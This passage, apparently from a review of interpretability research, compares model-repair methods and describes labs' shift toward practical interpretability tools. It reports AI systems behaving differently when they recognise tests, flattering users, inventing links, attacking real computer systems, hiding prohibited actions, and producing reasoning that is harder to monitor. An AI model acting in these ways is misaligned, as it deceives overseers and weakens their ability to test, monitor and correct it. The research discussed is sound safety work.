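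Inoculation prompting is a repair that needs no internal access. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model can learn the trait as a response to that instruction rather than as a general habit. The developer removes the instruction afterwards. This helped with traits the researchers had planted in the data, such as a tendency to mention goblins. On the safety problem, they could not get consistent improvements from it and left it out of the results. Reward shaping, which does use internal access, was the most consistent method across four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Of these studies of language models, this one comes closest to comparing repairs with and without internal access on the same fault, and the internal method did better. But the researchers do not report how much effort they put into improving each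 method.

The repairs were less precise than the formula implies. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model often also used fewer tables and emojis. Probes trained to detect one kind of formatting tended to respond to elaborate formatting in general. Autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the formatting less overall. Smith and colleagues' negative result therefore does not hold for every task.

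Rare faults were harder to repair. The team found four that appeared only with certain prompts: flattering users who proposed theories in physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links to resources on sensitive subjects. The best repair reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

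In the fan fiction case, training still strengthened the behaviour somewhat after the researchers removed matching entries from Dolci. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training. They think the model had already learned the behaviour there, and that related material in Dolci was enough to bring it out. If they are right, removing more entries from Dolci would have achieved little, and a developer who knew only that the fault had persisted might have wasted several rounds of training trying it.

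### From complete explanation to practical tools

The largest interpretability teams have moved towards work they can judge by its usefulness. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving practical problems directly and measuring its progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, ties this work to testable tasks on current models, which is close to what Casper had asked for.

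One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. The test results alone could not show whether its good behaviour depended on this recognition. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. A team without access to the model's internals could write more realistic tests, but it could judge whether the model took them for real only from what the model wrote.

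Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. For most of its history, the team had tried to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

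Methods for diagnosing failures without access to a model's internals may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a trace is among the easiest ways to diagnose a failure, and it revealed the "bad boy" persona in OpenAI's experiment, but it would have revealed nothing if the model had not written its reasoning down. Simple methods that compare well on one generation of models may therefore not do so on the next.

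Another reason is that developers now have serious failures to explain. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide prohibited actions. Investigators want to know what in the situation led a model to act as it did, and they may not be able to learn this from a record of the action alone. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
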